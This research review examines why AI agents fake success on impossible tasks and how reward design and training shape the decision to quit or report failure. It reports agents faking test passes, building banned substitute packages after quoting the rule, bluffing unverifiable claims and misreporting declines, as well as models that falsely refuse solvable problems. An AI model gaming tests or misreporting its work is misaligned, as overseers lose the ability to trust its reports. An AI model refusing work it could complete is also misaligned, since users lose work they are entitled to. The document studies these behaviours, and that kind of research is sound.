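| The tool and a general policy against gaming tests | 16 | 5 |
| The tool, the policy and a ban on substitute packages | 2 | 0 |
| An instruction to stop and explain, and the ban | 3 | 0 |
| The same instruction and ban, and a tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool in any of the 48 runs where it was offered by itself, 32 of which were on impossible setups. A way to quit is useful only to an agent that has some reason to prefer it, and these agents were asked to make tests pass and had no rule against faking a pass.

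Under the ban, with the instruction to stop and explain, Qwen faked only 3 of 16 setups, but the other 13 runs continued until they reached the 60-step limit. When Matter added a tool that ended the run, Qwen reported failure in 15 of 16 runs. Matter didn't test the same tool and instruction without the automatic ending, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the ending.

The same remedy didn't transfer easily to the existing agents. When Matter gave SetupX a text command for reporting failure, the agent still faked 7 of 16 setups, down from 15. It faked none once Matter had turned all its actions into native tool calls, which are structured requests instead of text commands. With the same change, Repo2Run still faked 13 of 16. It faked none when Matter also replaced its original instructions, which stressed passing the tests and repeated the point after every step.

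### How many refusals concern impossibility?

Agents also have good reasons to hold back from some tasks that they could complete. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services such as email, files and banking. The models should have carried out one task in each pair. The other was the same except for one change that made it right to refuse or ask a question. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have abstained from.

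Only 100 of the 263 pairs involve impossibility, so the lower figure doesn't measure how well the models recognise impossible tasks. In 32 of those 100 pairs, the instructions contradict each other. In 34, the agent lacks a tool it needs, and in another 34 a necessary tool fails every time. Of the remaining pairs, 99 involve missing, ambiguous or conflicting information, which the user could often clear up. The other 64 involve actions that the agent could take but that might do serious harm.

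The models handled missing or failing tools much better than contradictory instructions. When a model had succeeded on the workable version of a task, it correctly abstained from the impossible version about 78% of the time if a tool was missing, 76% if a tool kept failing, and only 37% if the instructions were contradictory. These figures are averages of the results Liu and colleagues report for each model.

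The models were better at noticing that they lacked a tool than that the user's request was impossible for anyone. This may be because a missing tool prevents the agent from finishing, while an agent can carry out half of a contradictory request and ignore the rest. For example, seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

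An agent that simply didn't act also didn't count as abstaining. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no wrong action but never told the user that it had stopped or why. Without an explanation, the user can't correct the request or find someone with the missing tool.

### Stopping too soon

An agent that quits too readily will avoid false results but give up on tasks it could have completed. In 2025, a dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by researchers at Apple, showed how hard it can be to identify this mistake. The researchers gave reasoning models increasingly large versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, up to a certain size. Beyond that size, their accuracy collapsed and they wrote less, even though they had room for more.

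This looked like premature quitting, but critics pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. A score that counts only solved puzzles doesn't show whether stopping was sensible or premature. Unsolvable puzzles can't explain the whole result, however, because the Tower of Hanoi always has a solution.

More recent results give an upper limit on how often agents stop when they should have acted. In the AgentAbstain tests, models failed 19.4% of the tasks on which they should have acted. Some of those failures were mistakes in carrying out the task, so false stops must have been less common. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should have abstained (79.0%) than when it should have acted (76.5%). Its caution may have led it to give up on some tasks that it could have done. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was at the other extreme, with 43.6% when it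 should have abstained and 91.7% when it should have acted.

Agents also stop early because they think they have finished. Matter cites DeployBench, a 2026 test in which agents set up software from research papers so that a particular experiment would run. Of 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent stopped too soon, after checks that didn't cover everything the task required. Since these agents hadn't concluded that the task was impossible, a better estimate of solvability wouldn't have helped them, though more thorough checks might have.

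So far, abort options seem to cause few false stops. In Matter's experiments with the simpler agent, only one setup was solvable, but every run on it succeeded and none reported it as impossible. Matter also describes experiments by Gomez (2026) on eight models, in which a reporting channel and a policy against gaming tests cut cheating from 23.6% to 5.3% with no detectable loss of completed tasks.

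Even a low rate of false stops could matter in everyday use, where most tasks are solvable. Suppose an agent stops on 80% of impossible tasks and wrongly stops on 5% of solvable ones. In a test where half of the tasks are impossible, only 6% of its stops will be mistakes. If one task in twenty is impossible, more than half will be mistakes. A user who keeps finding that "impossible" tasks can be done will soon ignore the agent's reports.

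### What conduct reveals about belief

An agent may judge a task impossible and still produce a result. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on contradictory tests when it had no option to abort. Adding that option changed what it did on the same tests, with the same information available. The 54% rate therefore can't have been a good measure of how often GPT-5 had missed the contradiction.

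Vaid removed most of the doubt by adding a note to the record admitting that the test was faulty. When the models could also see an accepted cheat, Luna's cheating fell only from 95% to 81%, while GPT-4.1's fell from 86% to 44%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, some problems became apparent only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures to abstain on those tasks, the agent had already received the result that revealed the problem.

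In one of the more direct examples from Matter's logs, an agent quoted the rule against substitute packages and wrote that it should report the setup as impossible. It then reconsidered, reasoning that it was only "providing the missing dependency that the project requires", and made a substitute package. Matter cautions that such logs show what an agent wrote before it acted, but not necessarily why it acted.

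The agent may also have changed its mind about what counted as finishing. Programmers often write stand-ins for packages they don't have, and another agent in the study reasoned that it was in a test environment where it was supposed to supply the package. Such an agent could believe that the original task was impossible and that an easier one would be acceptable. Someone who answers an anagram with a word that doesn't fit may be doing much the same.

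Refusals don't reliably show what an agent believes either. In 2.6% of the AgentAbstain runs that called for abstention, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined. An agent may also abort because its instructions describe exactly when to do so, even if it has no general ability to estimate its chances of success.

An experimenter could separate an agent's belief from its decision by asking it during a run how likely the task is to be solvable, and varying whether it can quit. If the option to quit reduced cheating but left the agent's estimates unchanged, it would have changed the agent's decision and not its belief. The forecasts Lin and colleagues collected in *BAGEN* didn't involve a decision about whether to quit, because the models were commenting on recordings of their own finished runs.

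The more often an agent cheats, the less its successes should convince the people who receive its work. Suppose the programmer's manager thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a bug is repairable and gives it to an agent that passes the tests on 80% of repairable bugs. A pass should raise the manager's estimate to only 0.69 if the agent also fakes a pass on 54% of unrepairable bugs, but to 0.93 if it fakes a pass on 9% of them. A failure is also more informative when the agent cheats less, and should lower the estimate to 0.25 at the 9% rate, compared with 0.39 at the 54% rate.

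## Why does a reward for completion alone distort the decision to quit?

Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, and a program grades each run. The simplest grade is a completion-only reward, which gives 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else, including an honest report that the task can't be done. With this reward, an agent loses nothing by continuing, learns only from tasks it can sometimes finish, and gains from any false claim of success that the grading program misses. All three distortions follow from the model of identical attempts. There is less evidence that they explain how current agents behave.

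### Nothing to lose by continuing

The programmer who starts with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2 quits after seven failures because each attempt costs 5 and a repair is worth 100. Suppose instead that attempts are free and quitting pays nothing. After fifty failures, the chance that the bug is repairable is about 1 in 47,000, and another attempt is worth about 0.0004. She should still try again, because quitting is worth zero. Her posterior affects how much she expects to gain by continuing, but not whether she should continue. Even a proof that the bug can't be repaired would give her no reason to stop, because she would get zero either way.

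Discounting later rewards doesn't make quitting the better choice. If each attempt's delay reduces the value of everything that follows by 5%, the next attempt is worth slightly less than 0.0004, and quitting is still worth nothing. Discounting only gives her a reason to try quick methods first. A limit on the number of attempts doesn't make quitting better either, since she should use them all.

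The table shows what would make her quit.

| What she faces | When she should quit |
|---|---|
| Free attempts, and nothing for quitting | Never |
| The same, with a 5% discount per attempt | Never |
| Free attempts, and 40 for quitting | Only when she runs out of attempts |
| 40 for quitting, and a 5% discount per attempt | After 9 failures |
| A cost of 5 per attempt | After 7 failures |
| Free attempts, but a long queue of similar bugs | After 6 failures |

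A payment for quitting makes her quit early only if another attempt puts the payment at risk or reduces its value. With the discount, each further attempt costs her 2 of the 40.

In the last row, she wants to repair as many bugs as possible in a fixed time, and getting started on a new one takes as long as three attempts. If she moves on from each bug after six failures, she averages about 0.058 repairs in the time one attempt takes. A seventh attempt on the same bug would have only a 0.056 chance of success, so she should move on. Although she is rewarded only for completion, she has a reason to quit because she can use the time on another bug. But if training scores each task separately, an agent that quits one task early can't spend the saved time on another.

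A language model that must answer a question in one go has the same problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that if a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three tries it gave three different wrong dates. A random date is right about once in 365 times, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

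Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten popular tests of language models. Nine of them, including SWE-bench, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know." A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. The researchers propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and telling the model about the penalty, so that answering raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points.

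The argument is about which behaviour scores best. It doesn't show how much of a model's guessing comes from training on such scores. A benchmark also isn't itself a training reward, although developers want their models to do well on both.

### Practising on tasks that can be done

A developer could correct the payoff by subtracting 5 from the agent's reward for each attempt. But the point at which the agent quits would still depend on its training tasks, most of which are usually solvable because developers build them from problems with known answers.

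Suppose 99% of the training tasks are solvable, and q is 0.2 as before. An agent with a prior of 0.99 then quits only after 26 failures, which is the right time to quit in training. But if the agent moves to a job where only 60% of tasks are solvable, and can't tell that the mix has changed, it will still wait for 26 failures before quitting. The table shows its average net gain per task.

| Quitting point | 99% of tasks solvable | 60% of tasks solvable |
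|---|---|---|
| After 7 failures | 58.3 | 21.6 |
| After 26 failures | 72.7 | −7.1 |

The more persistent agent does better in training and worse than useless on the job, where it would lose less by never starting.

An agent trained only on solvable tasks may end up with a prior of 1 that a task is solvable, which no number of failures can lower. Under the Beta(1,4) distribution used earlier for an unknown success rate, it would still quit after fifteen failures because it would expect success to take too long, but it would have no reason to report that the task might be impossible.

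Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small language models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, nearly all answerable. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, each model refused at most 2% of a set of problems that people had confirmed were unanswerable, for example because a necessary number was missing.

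Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for refusing to answer them. Three of the models refused 73% to 90% of the unanswerable test problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 1%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 5 percentage points on four of five tests and by up to 10 on the fifth.

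The new problems in this experiment changed how often the models met a question with no answer, and they also let the models earn a reward for refusing for the first time. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training tasks from the effect of the reward. Testing the tasks alone would have required adding the unanswerable problems without rewarding refusals, which would probably have had little effect in the most common kind of training.

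### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Many developers train models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125. The successful attempt scores 0.875 above the average and the others score 0.125 below it. If all eight fail, they all score the average, so none becomes more or less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a task whose attempts all get the same reward contributes nothing to learning.

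An accurate grader gives zero to every attempt at an unsolvable task, including attempts in which the model recognises that the task is unsolvable and says so. Adding unsolvable tasks to the training set therefore doesn't teach the model that such tasks exist. Even if 40% of the tasks were unsolvable, the model would learn only from the other 60%.

Solvable tasks teach the model not to quit. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two succeed and score 1, while five fail and one stops with an honest report, all scoring 0. The average is 0.25, so the report scores 0.25 below it, the same as the failures, and becomes less likely. Training on unsolvable tasks doesn't offset this effect, because it never encourages quitting.

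Hard tasks often give no signal either. Eight attempts all fail 17% of the time when the success rate is 0.2, and 92% of the time when it is 0.01. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies, including DAPO, which detects groups of attempts that give no signal and replaces them. This makes training more efficient, but it also removes the tasks on which an agent might have learned to give up.

Other remedies do get a signal from failed groups. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares each attempt with a fixed standard instead of the group's average, so when every attempt fails, training makes all of them less likely. The paper proves that this tends to raise the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds, which is useful on a hard task. But if an honest report counts as a failure, training makes it less likely too. If nothing the model does can change its chance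 of success on a task, the average effect is zero.

Partial credit can also give some failures higher scores than others. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that when every attempt in a group fails, training then reinforces the least bad one. If seven attempts score −1 and one scores −0.5, the −0.5 attempt is above average and becomes more likely. On an unsolvable task, this would teach an agent to make its work look as close to finished as possible.

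### When a false claim pays

Suppose the grader wrongly passes 5% of fake solutions, such as code written to satisfy the visible tests without doing the job. If a pass earns 1, faking a solution to an unsolvable task earns 0.05 on average, while an honest report of failure earns nothing. Faking earns more on average at any error rate above zero.

The grader's mistakes also mean that training on unsolvable tasks can teach a model to fake solutions. If the model submits eight fakes, there is a 34% chance that at least one passes. If exactly one passes, it scores 0.875 above the group's average, and training makes that kind of fake more likely. Under a completion-only reward, faking is the only behaviour that training can reinforce on an unsolvable task.

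The programmer's numbers show when an agent that cares only about the reward should switch to faking. Suppose it has a limited number of submissions, and each fake has an independent 5% chance of passing. After six honest failures, another honest attempt has a 5.6% chance of success. After seven, the chance falls to 4.8%, so a fake is more likely to pass. The programmer quits at this same point when each attempt costs 5. The agent has also noticed that the task is probably hopeless, but it fakes a solution instead of stopping. If it knew a trick that always passed, its best move would be to use it immediately.

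An agent that is better at recognising unsolvable tasks could therefore fake more. If 60% of tasks are solvable and the agent can't tell which, an honest first attempt succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 5% for a fake. An agent that can tell gets the most reward by working honestly on the solvable tasks and faking the rest.

### Predicting when a model will learn to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied which rewards teach a model to make claims that nobody can check. In one task, a model labels a short Python function "correct" or "buggy". If it chooses "buggy", it must also give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. No test can prove that a function is correct, so the label "correct" always receives a fixed reward, b. The reward for "buggy" is r if the counterexample is valid and zero if it is invalid.

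On a buggy function, saying "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. Looking for a counterexample pays r only if the model finds one, which it does with probability q. (Bottman and Oblomkov write p for this probability, but it corresponds to the success rate per attempt.) The honest answer therefore pays more on average when

q × r / b > 1

For a model that finds a valid counterexample 77% of the time, r has to be at least 1.3 times b.

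Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles instead of code in most of their experiments, because they could generate as many as they liked and check every answer. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a certain conclusion follows. The model can prove that the conclusion follows, or show that it doesn't by listing everything that does. They deliberately gave a reward of b for claiming without proof that the conclusion follows, as the equivalent of calling a function correct.

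One experiment compared two rewards with the same average value at the start of training. The first gave r only for honest answers that passed the check. The second was a lottery that ignored the check and gave r for honest verdicts at random. It did so as often as the untrained model would have passed, so the model got no extra reward for improving at the task.

Experiments tested the prediction in seven settings: four with logic puzzles, two with code, and one in which a model could decline to answer school mathematics problems. They measured honesty on the cases where bluffing was possible. No run with q × r / b above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing, but most runs with a value well below 1 did.

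When the ratio was just below 1, the result depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four checked runs first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bluffs were replacing honest attempts, but the remaining attempts were improving, and q rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which was high enough for an honest answer to earn more reward than a bluff. Attempts didn't improve like this under the lottery, and all nine lottery runs below the threshold ended up mostly bluffing, while five of the nine matching checked runs ended mostly honest.

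Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction before running the hardest puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. They gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of ending mostly honest and expected every lottery run to collapse. None of the three checked runs ended mostly honest, but they were still 20% to 47% honest at the end, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs.

Raising the ratio r further did not always help. Before training, both code models called about three-quarters or more of correct functions correct, and they still did at a ratio of 2. At a ratio of 3, this fell to about half, because the large reward for finding bugs had taught the models to report bugs in correct functions too. At ratios just above 1, honesty fell early in training before recovering, because the models first learned to say "correct" about correct functions and began saying it about buggy ones as well.

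The models that collapsed on the easier puzzles still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle internally. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe on the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged afterwards. It still ranked the two kinds correctly 92% to 99% of the time, although its scores had shifted so far towards "follows" that its old cut-off no longer worked. A model can therefore stop reporting honestly even though it still has the information it needs to do so.

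A completion-only reward is an extreme case of Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison. It gives no reward for an honest report that a task can't be done, so r is zero, and the ratio is zero however good the model is at recognising unsolvable tasks. They didn't test that case. Their models were also small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and they ran most of the settings near the threshold only once or a few times. The bluff in their experiments was always rewarded, whereas a fake repair usually has to get past some tests.

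### Is the reward really to blame?

These calculations show which behaviour earns the most reward, but a trained model may not learn that behaviour, and it may not have a posterior. It might instead have picked up a habit of trying again whenever a test fails. Telling the model that 40% of its tasks are impossible would help if its problem were a wrong prior, but it might not change that habit.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind between what agents judge and what they do. The agents answered questions using a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. After each search, the researchers asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful. Where they recorded these judgments, the agents called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents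 each stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

This looks like an agent whose posterior no longer affects its decisions, but a completion-only reward doesn't fully explain it. An agent that cared only about completion would at least guess before its time ran out, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on its own only one of the 284 questions where it got five useless results in a row. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

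Zhang and colleagues at first didn't tell the agents that they were limited to eight actions or that a missing answer counted as wrong. Once they did, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. A completion-only reward favours this behaviour, at least when searching carries no penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning on whether its final answers were right. It was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures. But most of the models without that training didn't base their stopping on the evidence either, and Search-R1 used its own instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison what the training changed. Turning on reasoning mode made Qwen3-32B stop much earlier, whether or not the tool was about to recover.

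A better test compares one model before and after training. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, did this with two versions of the open model Qwen3. They trained them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and also tested them on Sudoku. One reward gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including a refusal. Another differed only in giving 0 for a refusal. The table shows how often a model that failed to solve a puzzle gave a wrong answer instead of refusing.

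| Model | Training | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 65.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal pays −1 | 99.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Refusal pays 0 | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Refusal pays −1 | 95.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Refusal pays 0 | 23.0% | 79.0% |

Training that treated refusals as failures nearly eliminated them on Countdown, as expected from the payoff argument. It made little difference on Sudoku, so the models may have learned something specific to Countdown rather than a general reluctance to quit.

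The comparison between the two rewards is the clearest test of the payoff's effect, and its results are mixed. Giving a refusal a reward of 0 instead of −1 had a large effect on the bigger model's Countdown answers and none on the smaller one's. Guan and colleagues think models refuse too rarely during training to learn much from the reward. If every attempt in a group is a wrong answer, the model can't learn from that group that refusing would have received a higher reward.

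Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, also varied the reward for giving up. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, a model trained with a reward of 0.8 for declining gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its success rate was just 3.1 percentage points lower. The effect is large, but the instructions also differed, because the first model was told to avoid guessing and the second was told always to attempt an answer.

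Comparisons between released models suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that models trained for reasoning are worse at declining unanswerable questions than the versions they came from, and its results suggest that the cause is the training stage that rewards checkable answers. But when one model in the same study, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it declined no more often on one set of questions and less often on another. Its training hadn't changed, so the amount of reasoning can affect how often a model declines, separately from the reward.

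Real training often includes more than a reward for completion. Some developers penalise long answers, which in effect penalises each extra step and should make quitting more attractive. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found this effect. Current agents do sometimes quit. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 faked far fewer repairs when it could stop and ask for a human. An agent trained only to maximise completion would have had no reason to use that option, so other parts of GPT-5's training must have had some influence.

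Most of the before-and-after evidence comes from puzzles and mathematics questions that a model answers in one go. Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, which requires a series of moves that can't be undone. They report that their method, which rewards a safe fallback, raised the model's success rate and reduced its errors. But no published experiment seems to have compared when the same agent quits long tasks, such as software repairs, after training with and without a completion-only reward, with everything else held the same. Such an experiment could vary the share of unsolvable tasks separately from the reward for reporting them. If the argument about failed groups is right, adding unsolvable tasks without that reward should barely change when a GRPO-trained agent quits, as long as the grader doesn't accept false solutions.

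## Can training teach a model when to quit?

Training can teach a language model to report that a problem is unsolvable, if developers train it on unsolvable problems and reward correct reports. One small model went from recognising 39% of unsolvable problems to 88%, and it also solved more of the solvable ones. But most of this work uses single questions, and models do much worse on kinds of problem they haven't practised. On a long task, rewarding correct reports makes an agent more honest when it stops, but gives it no reason to stop early.

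### Making problems that have no solution

In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a method they call UnsolvableRL. The method needs unsolvable problems that look like solvable ones, because otherwise a model could tell the two apart without reasoning.

A program can confirm that a puzzle is unsolvable by checking every possibility. In Game24, the player combines a few numbers to make 24, so the program draws numbers at random and keeps the sets that can't make 24. For mazes, the program starts with a solvable maze and puts a wall on a square along the route. If a detour remains, it discards the maze or blocks the detour too. The closed maze may differ from the open one by a single square, so the model usually has to explore the maze to find out whether it can be solved.

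Competition mathematics has no such program, so the researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-Reasoner. It solved an existing problem, planned a contradiction and rewrote the problem to contain it. One problem concerns the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 when you change any one of its digits to 1. That number is 5694. The rewritten version adds the condition that 5694 and 5 + 694 leave the same remainder when divided by 7, with letters in place of these numbers. The remainders are actually 3 and 6, but a solver has to find 5694 before it can see that the conditions conflict.

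A model then looked for the contradiction in each new problem. If the model missed it, the researchers showed it the plan and asked again. They kept only the problems the model classified as unsolvable. They checked the test problems by hand but relied on models to check the training problems, so a few training labels may be wrong. The training set had 348 solvable problems and 289 unsolvable ones.

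### When "unsolvable" is the best answer

The model could give a solution, answer "unsolvable", or say that the problem was beyond its capabilities.

| Answer | If the problem is solvable | If it is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| A solution | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

In the last row, β is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that were right, τ is a target for that share, and λ sets the size of the reward. If three of twelve attempts were right and the target is 0.4, the reward for admitting defeat is 0.15λ. If nine were right, the reward is −0.35λ. The target rises during training because a model that improved past a fixed target would lose reward whenever it admitted defeat.

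Leaving that answer aside, suppose the model thinks the problem is solvable with probability π, and would then solve it with probability q. An attempt earns πq on average. Answering "unsolvable" earns

(1 − π) × 1 − π × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5π

so it is the better answer when

π < 1/(1.5 + q)

A model that solves half of the solvable problems it tries should answer "unsolvable" when π, the probability that the problem is solvable, is below 0.5. A model that solves only a tenth of them has less to gain from trying, so it should answer "unsolvable" when π is below 0.625.

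Without the penalty, the limit would be 1/(1 + q), so the weaker model should answer "unsolvable" unless it was at least 91% sure that a solution existed. Peng and colleagues make this calculation to explain why they added the penalty.

About 55% of the training problems are solvable. Even with the penalty, a model that can't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones, and solves fewer than a third of the solvable ones, gets the highest reward by calling every problem unsolvable.

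### What UnsolvableRL changed

| Model | Solvable problems solved, before and after | Unsolvable problems recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.4% → 69.4% | 38.8% → 87.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 15.9% → 51.3% | 34.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.0% → 25.5% | 41.7% → 76.4% |

A model that called everything unsolvable would score 0% on solvable problems and 100% on unsolvable ones, an average of 50%. Qwen3-4B averaged 78% after training, so it had clearly learned to tell many solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Qwen3-1.7B averaged only 51%. It solved none of the mazes and recognised 95% of the easy unsolvable ones, about what it would score by calling nearly every maze unsolvable. If a model can't solve mazes, the reward favours calling a maze unsolvable when the chance that it is solvable is below 0.67, and only 63% of the training mazes were solvable. But the model had similar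 scores before training, so the reward may only have failed to correct this behaviour.

Rewarding Qwen3-4B for responding that a problem was beyond its capabilities had little visible effect. It gave this response 5.9% of the time before training and 6.9% after. It never gave this response on competition mathematics, although it still failed about 30% of the solvable problems there.

Peng and colleagues also ran shorter training with parts of the method removed. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

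| Training problems | Penalty | Solved | Recognised as unsolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable only | No | 57.7% | 62.6% |
| Solvable only | Yes | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| Both kinds | No | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Both kinds | Yes | 62.6% | 81.5% |

All four versions solved far more than the untrained model's 43.4%, so most of that improvement probably came from practice. When every training problem is solvable, answering "unsolvable" is always a mistake, and the penalty teaches the model to stop giving that answer. The effect was strongest in Qwen3-1.7B, which recognised only 4.2% of unsolvable problems after training.

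The first row is harder to explain, because the Qwen model recognised more unsolvable problems than before even though "unsolvable" was never a correct answer in that training. By contrast, Llama3-8B's recognition rate fell from 34.6% to 4.1%, as expected from the payoffs. Perhaps the Qwen model became better at searching through the possibilities, which would also help it show that none of them works.

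A heavier penalty should make a model answer "unsolvable" much less often. With q at 0.5, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 lowers the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.29. But in a test after 40 training steps, the share of unsolvable problems that the model recognised fell only from 75.8% to 69.4%. Either its probability estimates for most problems were already fairly close to 0 or 1, or 40 steps were too few to change its answers much.

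### Paying for the right explanation

Someone who learns only that a problem is unsolvable still doesn't know what to fix. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore rewards a model for saying what is missing. One of its questions defines x by an equation and asks for x² + y without defining y. The model should say that it doesn't know and that it needs the value of y.

They started with Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned it on about 4,600 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, with about 30% unanswerable questions. On those, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if a second small model judges that the explanation names the right gap. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. (Following the required format earns another 1 on every question.)

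Let m be the chance that the model names the right gap when there is one. Abstaining on an unanswerable question then earns a = 0.3 + 0.7m on average, and it is the better choice when the probability that the question is answerable is below

a/(1 + a + q)

With q at 0.5, this threshold is 0.4 for a model that always finds the gap and 0.17 for one that never does. So a model that can't explain what is missing should guess unless it is at least 83% sure that there is no answer. This makes a blanket "I don't know" a poor strategy, but it also discourages quitting when a model correctly suspects a problem but can't say what it is.

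| Version of the model | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: and names the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Before training, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without the penalty for refusing | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
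| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Abstain-R1 has only 3 billion parameters, but it identified what was missing from the unanswerable questions more often than the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which did so for 46.5% of them.

Learning to abstain seems to have made Abstain-R1 worse at answerable questions. The version that never saw an unanswerable question in training got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, ten percentage points more than Abstain-R1, and almost never refused one. Liang, Zhai and Kang conclude that performance on answerable questions didn't suffer, which is true in comparison with the untrained model.

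### Quitting problems the model could solve

Without the penalty for refusing, the model said "I don't know" to more than a third of the answerable questions. Training can also cause false stops if it rewards giving up on problems that are hard to solve in one attempt.

Guan and colleagues trained two models. Rewarding refusals more than wrong answers didn't help the smaller one, probably because it refused too rarely. Their solution, CaRL, turns each wrong answer into a refusal. It keeps the model's reasoning, removes the answer, and has the model apologise and summarise its progress. This edited attempt gets a reward of 0 and joins the training data beside the original, which gets −1. A group in which every attempt failed now contains two different rewards, so the model can learn from it.

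Suppose the model attempts a puzzle 16 times, never refuses, and succeeds k times. Training adds 16 − k edited refusals, and the average reward is

(2k − 16)/(32 − k)

This is below zero when k is less than 8. A refusal earns 0, which is then above average, so training makes refusing more likely on any puzzle the model solves less than half the time.

On Countdown, CaRL cut the share of failures that ended in a wrong answer from 65.5% to 7.0% for the smaller model and from 78.6% to 1.0% for the larger. Both models also solved slightly more puzzles than before. On Sudoku, which they hadn't practised, wrong answers fell from 80% or more of failures to 43.0% for the smaller model and 36.0% for the larger. The larger model solved 5.9 percentage points fewer Sudokus, but ordinary training for accuracy lowered its score by 7.1 points, so the refusals may not have caused the drop.

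A limit of one-half makes sense when the model gets one graded answer. But if it solves a puzzle three times in ten and can check its own work, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time. An agent that can retry should keep working on many problems that this reward trains it to refuse.

The most extreme false stops in the study came from supervised fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues trained the same two models to copy a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals. Both did well on Countdown, but on Sudoku they refused at least 90% of the time and solved none of the puzzles. Before training, they had solved about half.

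### Learning what artificial problems look like

Sudoku needs much longer reasoning than Countdown, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to refuse whenever their reasoning ran long or the puzzle looked unfamiliar, neither of which is good evidence that a puzzle is unsolvable.

UnsolvableRL's puzzles may teach similar shortcuts. In one, the model has to find a round trip that visits every point on a map once. The program makes many of the unsolvable maps by adding dead ends or cutting the map in two. After training, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the unsolvable maps but found a route on only 41.1% of the solvable ones. The model may have been reasoning correctly, since a dead end proves that there is no round trip. But a map can be unsolvable without dead ends, and practice at spotting them wouldn't help with that map.

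Kinds of puzzle that weren't in the training data are a better test. After training, the same model recognised 15.8% of unsolvable sliding-tile puzzles, up from none. It recognised 87.0% of unsolvable logic puzzles about who lives in which house, but solved only 8.8% of the solvable ones. For both kinds, the average of its scores on solvable and unsolvable puzzles was below the 50% it would get by calling every puzzle unsolvable.

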